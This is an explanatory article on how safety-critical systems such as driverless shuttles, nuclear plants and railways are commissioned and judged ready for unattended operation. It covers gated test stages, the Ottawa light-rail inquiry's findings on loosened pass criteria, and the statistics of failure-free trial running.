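# How safety-critical AI systems are commissioned and judged ready for unattended operation

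## What does commissioning mean, and what counts as a fault?

Commissioning is the planned work of testing an installed system and bringing it into operation. It comes between construction and ordinary service, and engineers do it for systems whose malfunction could hurt people, such as nuclear plants, railway signalling or driverless buses. The safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides the process into making the finished systems and components work and verifying that they match the design and perform as required.

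Commissioning proceeds in stages because each stage exposes more people to whatever is still wrong. Early tests risk little beyond the equipment. Later tests involve staff and then the public, and by the end nobody is there to correct mistakes. *Energy Storage System Commissioning*, a handbook chapter on large batteries by Schoenung, Borneo and Schenkman, calls commissioning a "gated series of steps". The gates matter as much as the steps, because at each gate somebody must have the power to refuse to let the system move to the next stage.

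### A shuttle from first plans to daily service

This section's example is an imagined town that wants a driverless shuttle between a housing estate and a tram stop. The Finnish city of Tampere has such a service. *Driverless robot bus* (Tamminen, 2026), a notice from the city, lists its two main steps as operation with a safety driver on board from November 2025 and without one from 24 June 2026. The imagined town follows a similar path, but the example also describes the steps in between.

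Before any equipment arrives, the town proposes an operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks it wants the authorities to approve for the shuttle. According to Dawn.fi's *Kuski lähti, etävalvonta tuli* (2026), a Finnish news report, the bus in Tampere keeps to one route with no intermediate stops and never exceeds 25 kilometres an hour. Each limit removes situations that would otherwise need testing.

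The town also writes readiness criteria, which are conditions the project sets in advance and the system must meet before the next stage may begin. One criterion might require the shuttle to stop short of a child-sized dummy at every crossing on the route, by day and by night. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Facilities Commissioning* (2019), a non-mandatory guide for nuclear projects, uses the term "acceptance criteria" for much the same idea. It also recommends that staff carry out each operating procedure at least twice, without equipment failures or operator errors, before the readiness review. The criteria need to be set early because a team that has already seen the results, and has a launch date to keep, can easily persuade itself that the results are good enough.

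Installation comes next. Technicians check that the equipment matches the drawings, with each sensor in its specified place, and that the brakes respond. The town can stop the process by refusing to take delivery. Schoenung and colleagues describe using colored tags to show who controls the equipment at this point. A yellow tag marks equipment that works but remains under the contractor's control, and a blue tag marks equipment that the owner has taken over. The tags help prevent anyone from switching on a machine that runs but still lacks a safety interlock.

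Engineers then test whether the parts work, singly and together. The U.S. Department of Energy recommends starting with components and moving up through systems to the whole facility, so that engineers find a defective part before other equipment depends on it. For the shuttle, they would test the laser distance sensor on a bench, then the emergency braking as a whole, then complete journeys on a closed road with dummies in place of pedestrians. Some tests deliberately cause a fault to see whether the system fails safely. Battery owners disconnect the finished system from the grid, and the shuttle's engineers would cut its radio link. A joint test group of engineers, operators and the owner might have the power to halt the programme at this stage.

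Before the software controls the vehicle in traffic, the town can hold a silent trial, also known as shadow mode. In a silent trial, an AI system runs on live cases but its output is hidden from the people who act. Here, a human drives the real route while the software uses the same sensor data to compute when it would have braked, and engineers compare the two afterwards. They learn whether the output makes sense on real streets, without the software putting passengers at risk, but not how events would have unfolded under the software's control. For example, if the shuttle had braked two seconds before the driver did, the car behind would have behaved differently too. If the comparisons look bad, the town can refuse to let the software drive.

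In supervised running, a person watches the system and can intervene at once. The shuttle now drives itself among cars and cyclists, with a safety driver aboard, to test whether it copes with unscripted traffic. It may already carry passengers at this stage. City of Tampere's *Autonomous transport trial now starts with a charge* (2025) announced a regular service with paid fares from 17 November 2025, while the safety driver was still on the bus. The safety driver can stop any single journey, and the operator can suspend the service. The resulting record describes the shuttle and the driver together, so when the driver takes over and no incident follows, somebody still has to work out what the shuttle would have done alone.

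Builders record the faults found during supervised running on a "punchlist" for repair, and rules vary on how many may remain open when the project moves on. The U.S. Department of Energy lets projects divide the list into items they must resolve before handover and items that can wait. Schoenung and colleagues are stricter about the start-up phase, which they consider incomplete until the team has corrected every item. The IAEA glossary distinguishes repairs, which address the weakness that let an event happen, from remedies, which address the reason nobody caught that weakness. If a sensor bracket cracks, for example, replacing it is a repair, while improving the inspection routine is a remedy.

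After a repair, the engineers have to check whether the fault is gone and whether anything else has changed. Suppose the shuttle used to brake for a harmless hedge, and the developers adjust the camera software until the shuttle no longer does. If the new version then misses a pedestrian in front of the hedge whom the old version detected, that is a regression, meaning a case the system handled correctly before an update and wrongly after it. The owner or independent checker who decides whether to accept the repair can send the shuttle back to an earlier stage.

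The town's next stage boundary is the removal of the safety driver. This is a hold point, which a project may cross only with a named body's approval. In Finland, the transport agency Traficom has that role, and CIVITAS's *Tampere advances remote controlled autonomous mobility through metaCCAZE* describes the work with Traficom to obtain the permit. In Norway, the Public Roads Administration authorised a bus without a safety driver on regular routes in Stavanger, according to Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver*.

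To get past the hold point, the town presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system that is safe enough still carries some risk after all safeguards are in place, which engineers call residual risk. The approving body has to decide whether the public should bear that risk. It also has to decide how long a supervised trial must last before its record provides useful evidence, which is a statistical problem.

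Once approved, the shuttle begins unattended running, which means that nobody on the spot is ready to take over, though remote staff may assist. Arrangements vary widely. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* reports that in Stavanger someone still rides along to help passengers, and the bus needs a control centre's permission to change lanes or overtake. AviationPros' *Autonomous Shuttles Begin Driverless Airside Operations at Tallinn Airport* describes staff shuttles that run without an onboard operator but with one remote supervisor for each vehicle. Both count as unattended because nobody aboard is there to take the controls, but neither shows that a vehicle could manage with no human help.

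A cautious town would begin unattended running with one shuttle, in daylight, with remote staff watching closely. Full operation starts when the town lifts these limits and the service becomes routine across the approved domain. The shuttle must then stay safe as the road, the fleet and the software change. The regulator can withdraw its approval, and the remote staff can intervene. In Tampere, passengers can also press an emergency stop button.

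Changes to the domain deserve particular suspicion. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, the Stavanger approval both removes the safety driver and allows a route considerably longer than the existing 2.6 kilometres. Three years on the old route, with its traffic lights, roundabouts and tunnel, are good evidence for those streets but weaker evidence for the new ones, which the bus will drive without a safety driver.

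### Random hardware faults and systematic faults

A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure occurs when the system stops doing what it should. A shuttle can have a fault for years without failing if the conditions that would trigger a failure never arise.

The usual way of sorting faults comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with control and protection equipment on which people's safety depends. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, quotes the two central definitions. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from the degradation of hardware. Ladkin explains, "It means that your kit breaks." The underlying random hardware fault appears at an unpredictable time through wear or physical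 failure of a part. For example, a connector on the shuttle corrodes and the camera stops working. Engineers can't predict when a particular connector will corrode, but they can predict fairly well how often it will happen across many connectors of the same type.

A systematic failure follows deterministically from a definite cause, which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. The underlying fault is in the design, code or training, so it is present in every copy and is triggered by particular conditions. Suppose the shuttle's braking program uses the wrong formula for steep hills. Every shuttle with that program will stop too late on a steep enough hill. Replacing the computer will not help, because the new one will run the same program. Adding a second, identical computer as backup would protect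 the shuttle well against a burnt-out circuit, but not against this fault.

According to the standard's notes, engineers can trigger a systematic failure at will by simulating its cause, which makes it a good target for testing once somebody suspects it. The notes add that engineers cannot accurately estimate how often the failure will occur, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to it. For example, the damage from a wrong formula for steep hills can range from none in a flat town to a great deal in a hilly one.

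Some failures are hard to classify as either random or systematic. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a reply to Ladkin, Morgan (2018) found the definition of random failure incomplete and asked about stray particles that flip a bit in a computer's memory. Nothing has worn out in that case, but the timing is as unpredictable as that of any part failure. Ladkin reads the standard as classing every failure that is not a random hardware failure as systematic, so the flipped bit would count as systematic even though it hardly fits that description.

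Software faults are systematic, as Lundteigen and Rausand state explicitly in their university slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*. The shuttle has two kinds of software. Conventional code consists of rules that a programmer wrote, such as one that keeps the vehicle still until every seatbelt is fastened. In a learned component, such as the program that picks out pedestrians in camera images, developers fitted the behaviour to data instead of writing it as rules. The component's mistakes match the description of a systematic fault reasonably well, because every shuttle with the same version has the same weakness, and certain scenes trigger it.

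IEC 61508's account of causes fits learned components less closely. Its examples are human errors in specification, design or implementation, whereas a learned component may fail to detect people in wheelchairs because few of them appeared in its training images, even though nobody wrote a wrong line of code. However, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (SIST, 2011), the Slovenian edition of the standard, includes data in its definition of software, and the numbers that a learned component acquires in training are data. A programmer can repair conventional code by correcting the faulty rule, but a learned component usually needs further training, which can alter its behaviour in cases that nobody meant to change.

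### Reliability and safety

Reliability means that a system keeps working. Safety means that it does no harm. IEC 61508 defines safety less absolutely, as "freedom from unacceptable risk", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

A system can be safe without being reliable, and the reverse. Suppose the town's shuttle stops for every blowing leaf and waits for a remote operator to release it. On a quiet street it will hurt hardly anyone, but it will be useless as transport. Suppose instead that it completes every journey on time for a year, but its software classifies a person lying in the road as flat tarmac. That shuttle has a perfect record of reliability but is unsafe, even though nobody lay in the road that year.

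Lundteigen and Rausand therefore classify failures as safe or dangerous by their effect, separately from their causes. A corroded connector that disconnects a camera causes a safe failure if the shuttle then stops, and a dangerous one if it drives on. Designers of road vehicles rely heavily on stopping as the safe response, and at 25 kilometres an hour it often is. But stopping can also create a hazard. Tamminen asks other road users in Tampere to keep their distance because the bus may brake very quickly, and a vehicle that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving.

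The same distinction helps in reading operators' figures. AviationPros reports that the maker of the Tallinn shuttles puts their average "autonomy rate" at 99.9%. That is an encouraging sign of reliability, but it doesn't show whether the remaining 0.1% consisted of harmless pauses or near misses, and a safety case would have to include that information.

### Three kinds of evidence

Engineers have three kinds of evidence for a safety case. The most direct comes from testing the system in situations the team designs. The team can repeat these as often as it likes and include events too dangerous to wait for, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. These tests work well against anticipated systematic faults, but they provide little evidence about situations nobody thought to test.

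Ordinary operation helps to fill that gap, since combinations occur on the street that no test designer would invent. They occur only at their natural frequency, though, so months of service may include thousands of parked cars and not one running child. The experience also comes from a particular software version, route and degree of supervision. If any of these changes, somebody has to argue that the old record still applies.

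An argument from the design can cover situations that the shuttle has not encountered in service or in testing. If a separate device caps the speed at 25 kilometres an hour, engineers can calculate how hard the shuttle could hit something, regardless of what the camera software detects. The calculation is valid only if its assumptions are true, and worn brakes or an icy road can make those assumptions false.

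IEC 61508 relies on a broader argument of this kind. Its introduction states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, yet a developer who has met all the standard's requirements may claim to have reached the target failure rate for a safety function. It is reasonable to infer a sound product from careful work, but the inference depends on engineering judgement about how much care is enough, and nobody has measured the result.

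The Tampere notice draws on all three. Tamminen cites "experience and test results" as the basis for removing the driver, and separately mentions the low speed, the fixed route and the automatic stop, which are features of the design. The notice gives neither the criteria the bus had to meet nor the results it achieved, so a passenger who reads it can tell what kind of evidence the city relied on but cannot judge how strong it was.

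## How do plants, railways and ships move from first tests to full operation?

Nuclear engineers write down in advance which results will count as a pass at each stage and who may let the plant go on to the next one. The Tampere notice included neither. The main international guide to this work is the IAEA's *Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-28, 2014). It makes recommendations based on practice in the agency's member states, and each country's regulator decides what to require.

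### Nuclear plants, from tests without fuel to full power

The most important boundary in the sequence is fuel loading. Before it, a mistake can wreck equipment or injure a worker, but it can't start a nuclear accident. Engineers therefore test as much as they can without fuel. They test single components and systems, such as one cooling pump and its pipework, and then run the systems together. They also measure how much air leaks from the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor.

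Once the fuel is in, operators continue testing while the reactor is still subcritical, meaning that any chain reaction dies out by itself. They then bring the reactor to criticality, the point at which the chain reaction just sustains itself, and run tests at low power. After that they raise the power in steps, and might pause at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of full power to compare the measured temperatures with those predicted in the safety analysis. If a prediction is wrong at 25 per cent, the operators find out while they still have a wide safety margin.

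The order also depends on which systems protect the others. The IAEA advises teams to get certain systems running first so they can test the rest without endangering workers or the plant. Emergency cooling is an obvious candidate. The IAEA also warns that equipment can change after it is tested, while it stands idle and construction continues around it. For example, a standby generator that passed its test may fail to start months later.

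Each test procedure should contain acceptance criteria and, separately, criteria for judging whether the result is valid. For a pump, the acceptance criterion might be that it delivers at least 100 litres a second, and the validity criteria might be that the flow meter was in calibration and the valves were in their normal positions. If either validity criterion isn't met, a reading of 110 litres a second doesn't count as a pass, because it may not reflect the pump's normal flow.

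Each stage ends with a review of the results. The reviewers decide whether to continue and whether later stages need to change because a test went badly or never took place. In some countries the regulator sets hold points, which the plant can pass only with the regulator's agreement or formal approval. These are usually fuel loading, first criticality and the rise in power. Where contractors do the commissioning, the IAEA wants the plant's operator to review their work and set its own hold points.

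The IAEA expects all the tests of earlier stages to be satisfactorily complete before first criticality, before low-power tests and before the rise in power. If an issue is still open, the reviewers must explicitly accept it as one the project will clear before or during the next stage. This is looser than the battery rule of Schoenung and colleagues, but it gives each open item a deadline.

Commissioning can't test everything that matters. The tests should cover every mode the plant is designed to run in, but the IAEA rules out any test that has not been analysed and found safe, that falls outside the assumptions of the safety analysis, or that might damage the plant. Operators don't, for example, break a main coolant pipe at full power to test the emergency cooling. The safety case for severe accidents therefore has to rely on the design argument, supported by tests of the separate parts.

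The guide also calls for the full set of tests on every reactor at a site, even when their systems have the same design. Repeating the tests helps catch installation faults, such as a valve fitted backwards in only one reactor. It helps much less with systematic software faults, which the reactors share.

### Checking the staff and the management

Even when a nuclear plant's equipment works perfectly, its control room staff may never have run the plant, so the IAEA treats commissioning partly as training. Operators and maintenance staff should take part in the tests and use the normal operating procedures, which shows whether the procedures work and whether the staff know them. The regulator should also assess whether managers who have been supervising construction can supervise an operating reactor and carry out the emergency plan.

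The U.S. Department of Energy uses a formal examination of this kind, the operational readiness review, for its own nuclear facilities. Managers must first declare the facility ready, and a review team then checks their declaration. The team examines equipment and safety documents but spends much of its time on people. It interviews operators about what they would do in an emergency and watches a shift carry out procedures and drills. It also checks whether there are enough qualified staff and whether management finds and corrects its own problems. As with a punchlist, some findings can be resolved after start-up.

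The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, runs a comparable review. WANO's *Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) covers readiness for fuel loading, start-up and full-power operation. WANO accepts that some programmes will not be fully working when the reviewers arrive, but it asks for plans definite enough for them to judge readiness. A review that waited for every programme to be working would come too late to change anything. However, a plan to employ trained mechanics is weaker evidence of readiness than having them already in place. WANO's *Independent Oversight of Commissioning in Nuclear New Build Projects* (2024) sets out a framework for independent oversight of the commissioning programme itself, which WANO intends for any new nuclear plant.

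### Running with nobody beside the machine

Unlike nuclear control rooms, which always have people in them, the engine rooms of merchant ships have for decades been left empty for long periods, typically at night. SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, allows this if the ship is as safe as one with engineers on watch, and it requires documentary evidence that the ship is fit to run this way. Fire and flooding must trigger alarms automatically, and the alarms must reach engineers in their cabins.

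A shipowner who wants to run an engine room unattended usually turns to a classification society, a body that writes technical rules for ships and sends surveyors to check that ships meet them. During the sea trial, the crew leaves the engine room and the machinery runs unattended, while a surveyor looks for anything that would have needed someone to intervene. The crew also causes faults on purpose, for instance by stopping a generator to see whether another starts and takes the load. The trial tests an arrangement in which an engineer is asleep a few decks away, so it does not show that the ship could do without one.

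The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a longer trial for some drones, which it calls durability and reliability testing. The maker flies the drone for many hours under the conditions for which it wants approval, including night, wind, heavy loads and the largest number of drones that one pilot will supervise. The amount of flying depends on the risk to people below. To pass, the maker must finish without any failure that leads to loss of flight, loss of control, departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the zone set aside for one. A fault that ends in a safe landing in that zone does not count against the drone in the same way. This list establishes, before the first flight, which events the maker may explain away.

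### Ottawa writes its pass mark twice

The equivalent stage for railways is trial running, in which a new line runs its timetable without passengers. Ottawa's Confederation Line, a light-rail line with a tunnel under the city centre, had its trial running in the summer of 2019. Its trains have operators aboard, so the trial tested readiness for full public service, not for unattended running. The Rideau Transit Group (RTG), a private consortium, had built the line and was to maintain it for 30 years, while the train maker Alstom maintained the vehicles.

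After two derailments in 2021, Ontario set up a public inquiry led by a judge. Hourigan (2022), in *Report of the Ottawa Light Rail Transit Public Inquiry*, reconstructed the trial run from scorecards, emails, private messages and testimony. He describes heavy pressure on both sides. RTG had missed four handover dates for the line and stood to receive about 250 million Canadian dollars for reaching the last two milestones. The mayor had announced a September opening.

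The first compromise came before the trial began. The contract required RTG to reach "substantial completion" first. When RTG claimed to have done so in April 2019, the city rejected the claim and listed 130 issues, including defects that would keep 25 of the 34 vehicles out of use. An independent certifier, whose job was to judge whether RTG had met the contract, also rejected it. In July RTG applied again with several of the same issues still open, and the city agreed. The two parties signed a document that treated the open items as minor deficiencies, although both accepted that they were not minor. The certifier's lead told the inquiry that she could not have issued the certificate without this document.

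The contract specified little about the trial except that it would last 12 consecutive days, so the city and the builders had to write the pass criteria themselves, first in 2017 and again in 2019. Both versions are based mainly on the percentage of the planned distance that the trains run.

The 2017 criteria required at least 90 per cent on each day, no three days in a row below 94 per cent, and an average of at least 96 per cent over the best nine of the 12 days. The 2019 criteria required an average of 98 per cent over all 12 days, in line with the contract's in-service requirement.

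The gap between the two sets of rules is wider than two percentage points. The line could pass under the 2017 rules by running 96 per cent of its planned kilometres on nine days and 90 per cent on three scattered days. It would then have dropped 5.5 per cent of its planned kilometres over the whole period, against 2 per cent under the later rules. The city's director of rail operations told the inquiry that a day at 90 or 91 per cent would ruin passengers' journeys to work.

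Hourigan found that the parties had deliberately adopted the stricter version after considering the faults of the first. A manager from the construction consortium testified that the 2017 document had errors and would have been hard to apply. In the Ottawa Light Rail Commission's *Troy Charter* (2022), an interview transcript, Charter, a manager at the city's transit agency and a member of the review team, said he hadn't recalled the 2017 document while working on its replacement. If he had, he would have asked why the required ratios differed. The copy of the 2019 procedure that the inquiry's lawyer showed him is dated 31 July, two days after the trial began. So the stricter pass mark did come first, but it was documented later and more loosely than the word "criteria" suggests.

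### The trial, day by day

A six-person review team scored each day. Three members came from RTG's companies, and one each from the city, its transit agency and the certifier. They went through 21 items and then gave the day an overall score of pass, fail, repeat or restart. In the 2017 document, a day that missed a performance criterion had to be repeated, while a serious safety issue sent the trial back to day one. The parties could agree to pause the trial in exceptional situations, and under the 2019 procedure a pause meant restarting from the beginning.

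The trial started on 29 July despite poor results in the days before. Only four of the 15 trains needed for the morning service made it onto the line on 25 July, and only five on 26 July.

| Dates in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July | Fail, with less than 86% of planned kilometres run |
| 30 July | Repeat, at about 86% |
| 31 July | Poor results again; the review team paused the trial |
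| 3–6 August | New day one, then four passes; three of the four days fell below 98%, and 6 August reached only 91.1% |
| 7–8 August | Failures in nearly every category on 7 August, at 85.2%; 8 August was worse |
| 9–13 August | Five passes |
| 14–15 August | Both days failed badly and became repeats |
| 16 August | Pass at 92.3%, the first day under the 2017 criteria |
| 17–23 August | Further passes; the city and RTG declared the trial complete on 23 August |

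The new first day was a Saturday, when the timetable needed fewer trains. A day could also pass despite poor service. According to Hourigan, John Manconi, the head of the city's transport department, reportedly told the builders that even the days that passed in early August would have been "horrendous" for customers.

Some of this leniency was built into the scorecard. The review team could pass a day on which individual items had failed if it wrote a note explaining why. Only two of the 21 items covered maintenance. To score one of them, assessors checked at most five randomly chosen work orders a day, and they paid more attention to how well staff had filled in the forms than to the repairs. Even so, maintenance failed on 13 of 25 days. The team passed seven of those days overall, and five of the seven were among the 12 days that counted towards the final result.

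### Changing the pass mark during the trial

A year earlier, RTG had asked the city to ease the trial requirements, and the city had refused. Manconi told a council committee at the time that diluting them was "a risk that the City is not prepared to take."

After the failures of 7 and 8 August 2019, Manconi was looking for a way to let the builders pass. RTG's chief executive wrote in an email that Manconi had asked "what's in it for me" if he got them a pass, which Manconi denied. A manager on the builders' side said Manconi first proposed going back to the 2017 criteria, while Manconi and one of the city's consultants said RTG did. Hourigan did not think it mattered much who proposed it, since both parties wanted a pass, the city for political reasons and RTG for financial ones. RTG confirmed the change in a letter of 16 August.

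The City of Ottawa defended the change in its closing submissions to the inquiry. It described 98 per cent as a demanding target, denied any political pressure, and pointed to Alstom's commitment to provide additional resources. City witnesses said that staff had discussed the change thoroughly with their expert consultants. The letter of 16 August also stated that the line had already shown it could reach 98 per cent and could therefore move to a second phase under the older criteria, and that some of the delays were not the builders' fault.

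Hourigan rejected most of this. The line had not met the 98 per cent standard, no earlier plan contained a second phase, and the 2019 rules already allowed for delays that the builders hadn't caused. The consultant who was supposed to have joined the discussion didn't recall anyone asking his firm, and messages from the time suggest he was still working to 98 per cent. There was no written analysis of how the lower figure would affect passengers. Hourigan concluded that the line passed only because the parties changed the criteria and used their discretion to reach a pass. He attributed the decisions to pressure and expediency, and saw no reason to think the parties had acted in bad faith or foreseen the later problems.

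The city has a point about the target itself. Both parties had formally accepted the 96 per cent criteria in 2017, and a city may reasonably decide to open a railway that runs 96 per cent of its service. But by 16 August 2019 everyone had seen more than two weeks of results. They knew that the line was failing the 98 per cent standard and had a fair chance of meeting the 96 per cent one, so they learned very little from a pass. The city could have kept the 98 per cent standard, recorded a failure, and asked its elected council for permission to open anyway, so that the council knew what it was accepting.

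The parties also cut the number of vehicles that RTG had to make available from 34 to 26. Each train had two vehicles, so the requirement fell from 15 trains in service and two spares to 13 in service and no spares. Manconi said the reason was an analysis that had shown lower ridership than expected. Hourigan did not believe him, because the analysis dated from September 2018 and Manconi had rejected the same argument then. In return for the concessions, RTG had to put technicians on trains after the opening, including door specialists on every train.

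### What the council knew

Ottawa's councillors expected a rigorous test, as city staff had repeatedly told them that the trial required 12 consecutive days of regular service. On 31 July Manconi drafted a memo to tell them about the poor start and the pause, but the city manager, Steve Kanellakos, stopped it. Councillors received updates on 7 and 16 August, but neither mentioned the failures. The second described "significant progress" on the day RTG confirmed the lower standard.

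On 23 August Kanellakos told the council that the line had passed. He presented the 96 per cent standard as the city's target, based on industry best practice, and 98 per cent as an extra that RTG had wanted to attempt. He reported an average of 97 per cent over the 12 days. The average over all the days the trial ran was about 93.5 per cent, below the lowest 12-day average that could have passed even under the 2017 rules.

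Meanwhile the mayor, some of his staff and the councillor who chaired the transit commission were receiving results through a private message group as they came in. City officials argued that they had promised to report to the council only once the trial was over, and that the details were operational matters for staff. Hourigan found that they had made no such promise. He noted Manconi's admission that he feared the council would "ask too many questions", and concluded that Kanellakos had deliberately misled the councillors. This finding is much harsher than the one about the criteria. It also matters in practice, because the council was the only body that had both the power to stop the opening and no bonus or deadline of its own that depended on the trial.

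### After the opening

The line opened to the public on 14 September 2019. The city had rejected proposals for a gradual start, on the grounds that the contract entitled it to a fully working railway on the first day. It kept parallel buses running for three weeks. Faults in the doors and the train control system disrupted service that autumn. During the first winter, overhead wires failed, as did the heaters that keep track switches free of ice. In July 2020 inspectors found cracked wheels.

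On 8 August 2021 an empty train derailed after an axle bearing failed and a wheel came off. Alstom inspected the fleet and returned it to service. On 19 September a second train derailed with 12 passengers aboard and travelled another 427 metres before stopping. A gearbox had fallen off because Alstom's staff had not tightened the bolts properly when they reassembled the train after work prompted by the first derailment. Nobody was hurt in either accident. The line stayed shut until 12 November.

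The City of Ottawa argued that none of these problems went back to the trial, and blamed design, construction and maintenance, all of which were RTG's responsibility. Hourigan disagreed, and his case is strong for the early reliability problems. He replied that doors, brakes and switches had given trouble both before and after the opening, and that the missing spare trains directly affected the morning service.

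The argument is weaker for the derailments. A 12-day trial in August could not have revealed a bearing that would fail two years later, or bolts that had not yet been loosened. When Hourigan reported, the cause of the first derailment was still in dispute. Alstom's preliminary analysis pointed to loads on sharp curves and to the fit between wheel and rail. Engineers had noticed a poor fit before the opening and recommended a working group to monitor wear, but nobody set it up. A higher pass mark would not have prevented that failure to follow up.

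The winter failures are a problem of operating domain. Construction delays had confined winter testing to a laboratory, so the trial, however strict, could show only how the line ran in summer.

Ottawa tried a different arrangement in 2024 on its Trillium Line, an existing diesel railway that the city had rebuilt and extended. The trains ran to the timetable for 14 days and met a punctuality target. Staff then spent another week rehearsing disruptions, with no pass mark. Separating the two was sensible, because if a botched rehearsal can delay the opening, managers have a motive to rehearse only what they know will go well. But without a pass mark, nobody could delay the opening over a poor rehearsal, so the week trained staff without proving that they were ready. The smoother result doesn't show that the new format was better, because the Trillium Line was a simpler and more familiar railway.

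### What the practices have in common

All of these trials have criteria fixed in advance. Ottawa's 2019 trial did too, but the city had no safeguard against changing them. Within little more than a week, the two parties that most wanted the line to open had agreed to change the pass mark. Under SSG-28, even a change in the order of nuclear tests should get the same level of review as the original order, and the commissioning team, the plant's operator and, where necessary, the regulator should agree to it.

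Each case also has an independent check, but the checkers' powers differ greatly. A nuclear regulator can withhold permission even when the builder and the owner both want to proceed. Ottawa's certifier had no such power, because she had to apply whatever the city and RTG had agreed. Several city witnesses still took her signature to mean that the line was ready for the public, though she told the inquiry that it was not an opinion on reliability.

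A trial also needs a rule for failures. The FAA's rule is a short list of events that a drone maker can't have. Ottawa had rules for repeating and restarting, but the official average left out the days that the team repeated, which is largely why it was 97 per cent instead of 93.5. Reporting every day of running alongside the official score would have been easy. The rule should also specify whether the trial restarts after a repair, which matters most when the repair changes software.

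Finally, these trials test people as well as machines, and Ottawa tested its people badly. A month before the trial, one of the city's consultants rated the maintenance company's overall readiness at three or four out of ten, citing thin staffing and mechanics with little experience of inspecting the trains and tracing faults. During the trial, the company struggled to hand over the daily inspection sheets verifying that each train was safe to go out, and the scorecard did not cover them. A reviewer who spent one night in the depot watching the mechanics would have learned more than the team did from reviewing five work orders a day.

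## How much failure-free running is enough?

Ottawa's trial lasted 12 days because the contract required it. Engineers can instead calculate how long a system must run without failing to show that its failure rate is below a required limit. A train needs about three weeks without a breakdown to show that it breaks down less than once a week. Showing that a car kills somebody less than once per hundred million miles takes more driving than any ordinary trial can provide.

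### The zero-failure bound

If a machine fails at a constant average rate λ, and no failure makes another more or less likely, the probability that it runs for a time T without failing is e^(−λT). A pump that fails once every 100 hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of running for 100 hours without a failure and a 5 per cent chance of running for 300.

After a clean run of length T, engineers can use the same formula in reverse to find the highest failure rate λ at which such a run would still be plausible. If they set the threshold at a 5 per cent chance of a clean run, they solve e^(−λT) = 0.05 and get λ ≈ 3/T. In general, the upper bound on the rate at confidence C is −ln(1 − C)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so showing the same bound takes about 50 per cent more running. T can be hours, miles or any other measure of exposure.

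Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95 per cent chance of being better than the bound. That conclusion also requires an assumption about how likely the system was to be good before the trial began.

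Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, attribute the randomness of software failures to the software's surroundings. The program is either right or wrong for each input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. Software can therefore have a failure rate even though its faults are systematic, and that rate describes the software in a particular environment.

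### What three clean trials would show

A plant that runs for 30 days without a failure has run for 720 hours. Dividing by three gives 240, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the plant fails no more than once every 240 hours, or ten days. Most owners would want a much better plant than that, and they may well have one, but they can't establish that from this trial. The table shows how often plants of different quality would get through the 30 days.

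| True average time between failures | Chance of a clean 30-day run |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.4% |
| 10 days | 5% |
| 30 days | 37% |
| 100 days | 74% |
| 1 year | 92% |

A month-long test is long enough to expose a fault that appears every week. It does little to distinguish a plant that fails every 100 days from one that fails once a year, because both will usually pass.

Suppose a regulator asks for 50,000 driverless miles and the vehicle completes them without a crash. The upper bound on its crash rate is then one per 16,700 miles. Police-reported crashes in the United States occur about once every 530,000 miles, according to *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017). A vehicle that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

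Demonstrating with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle matches the human figure would take about 1.6 million miles without a crash. A vehicle exactly as good as human drivers would pass this test only 5 per cent of the time, so a developer who hopes to pass needs a vehicle considerably better than human drivers.

The best-known calculation for deaths is Kalra and Paddock's, published for the RAND Corporation in 2016 and summarised in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving vehicle does at least as well would take 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred vehicles averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Only a fleet already in large-scale service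 could do it in a reasonable time, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to put the vehicles into service.

Short trials are still worth running, although a trial without failures rules out only the worst systems. They catch faults that show up quickly, such as a valve fitted backwards, a door that jams every morning or software that brakes unnecessarily for hedges. One serious accident in the first 50,000 miles is also strong evidence against a claimed rate of one per 100 million miles.

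### Where the formula breaks down

Even these weak bounds depend on assumptions, and trials often violate them.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate. Wear raises the rate, as with the Ottawa bearing that failed two years after the trial, and a software update can raise or lower it. The formula therefore applies only to one version of the system, after the period when new parts fail from early defects and before parts start to wear out.

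Failures also have to be independent. Salako and Zhao examine what happens when failures cluster, since an input that makes the software fail tends to come with others like it. Suppose the shuttle passes the same crossing every ten minutes on one sunny afternoon. If it handles the crossing once, it will probably do so all afternoon, so the later passes add little evidence. In the most extreme version of their model, a system that succeeds once always succeeds, so a thousand failure-free tests are no more informative than one. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

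Somebody must notice every failure and record it properly. A safety monitor, for example, can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish the two. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when analysts try to use them cautiously. They also point out that a safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so engineers have to work out what would have happened without it.

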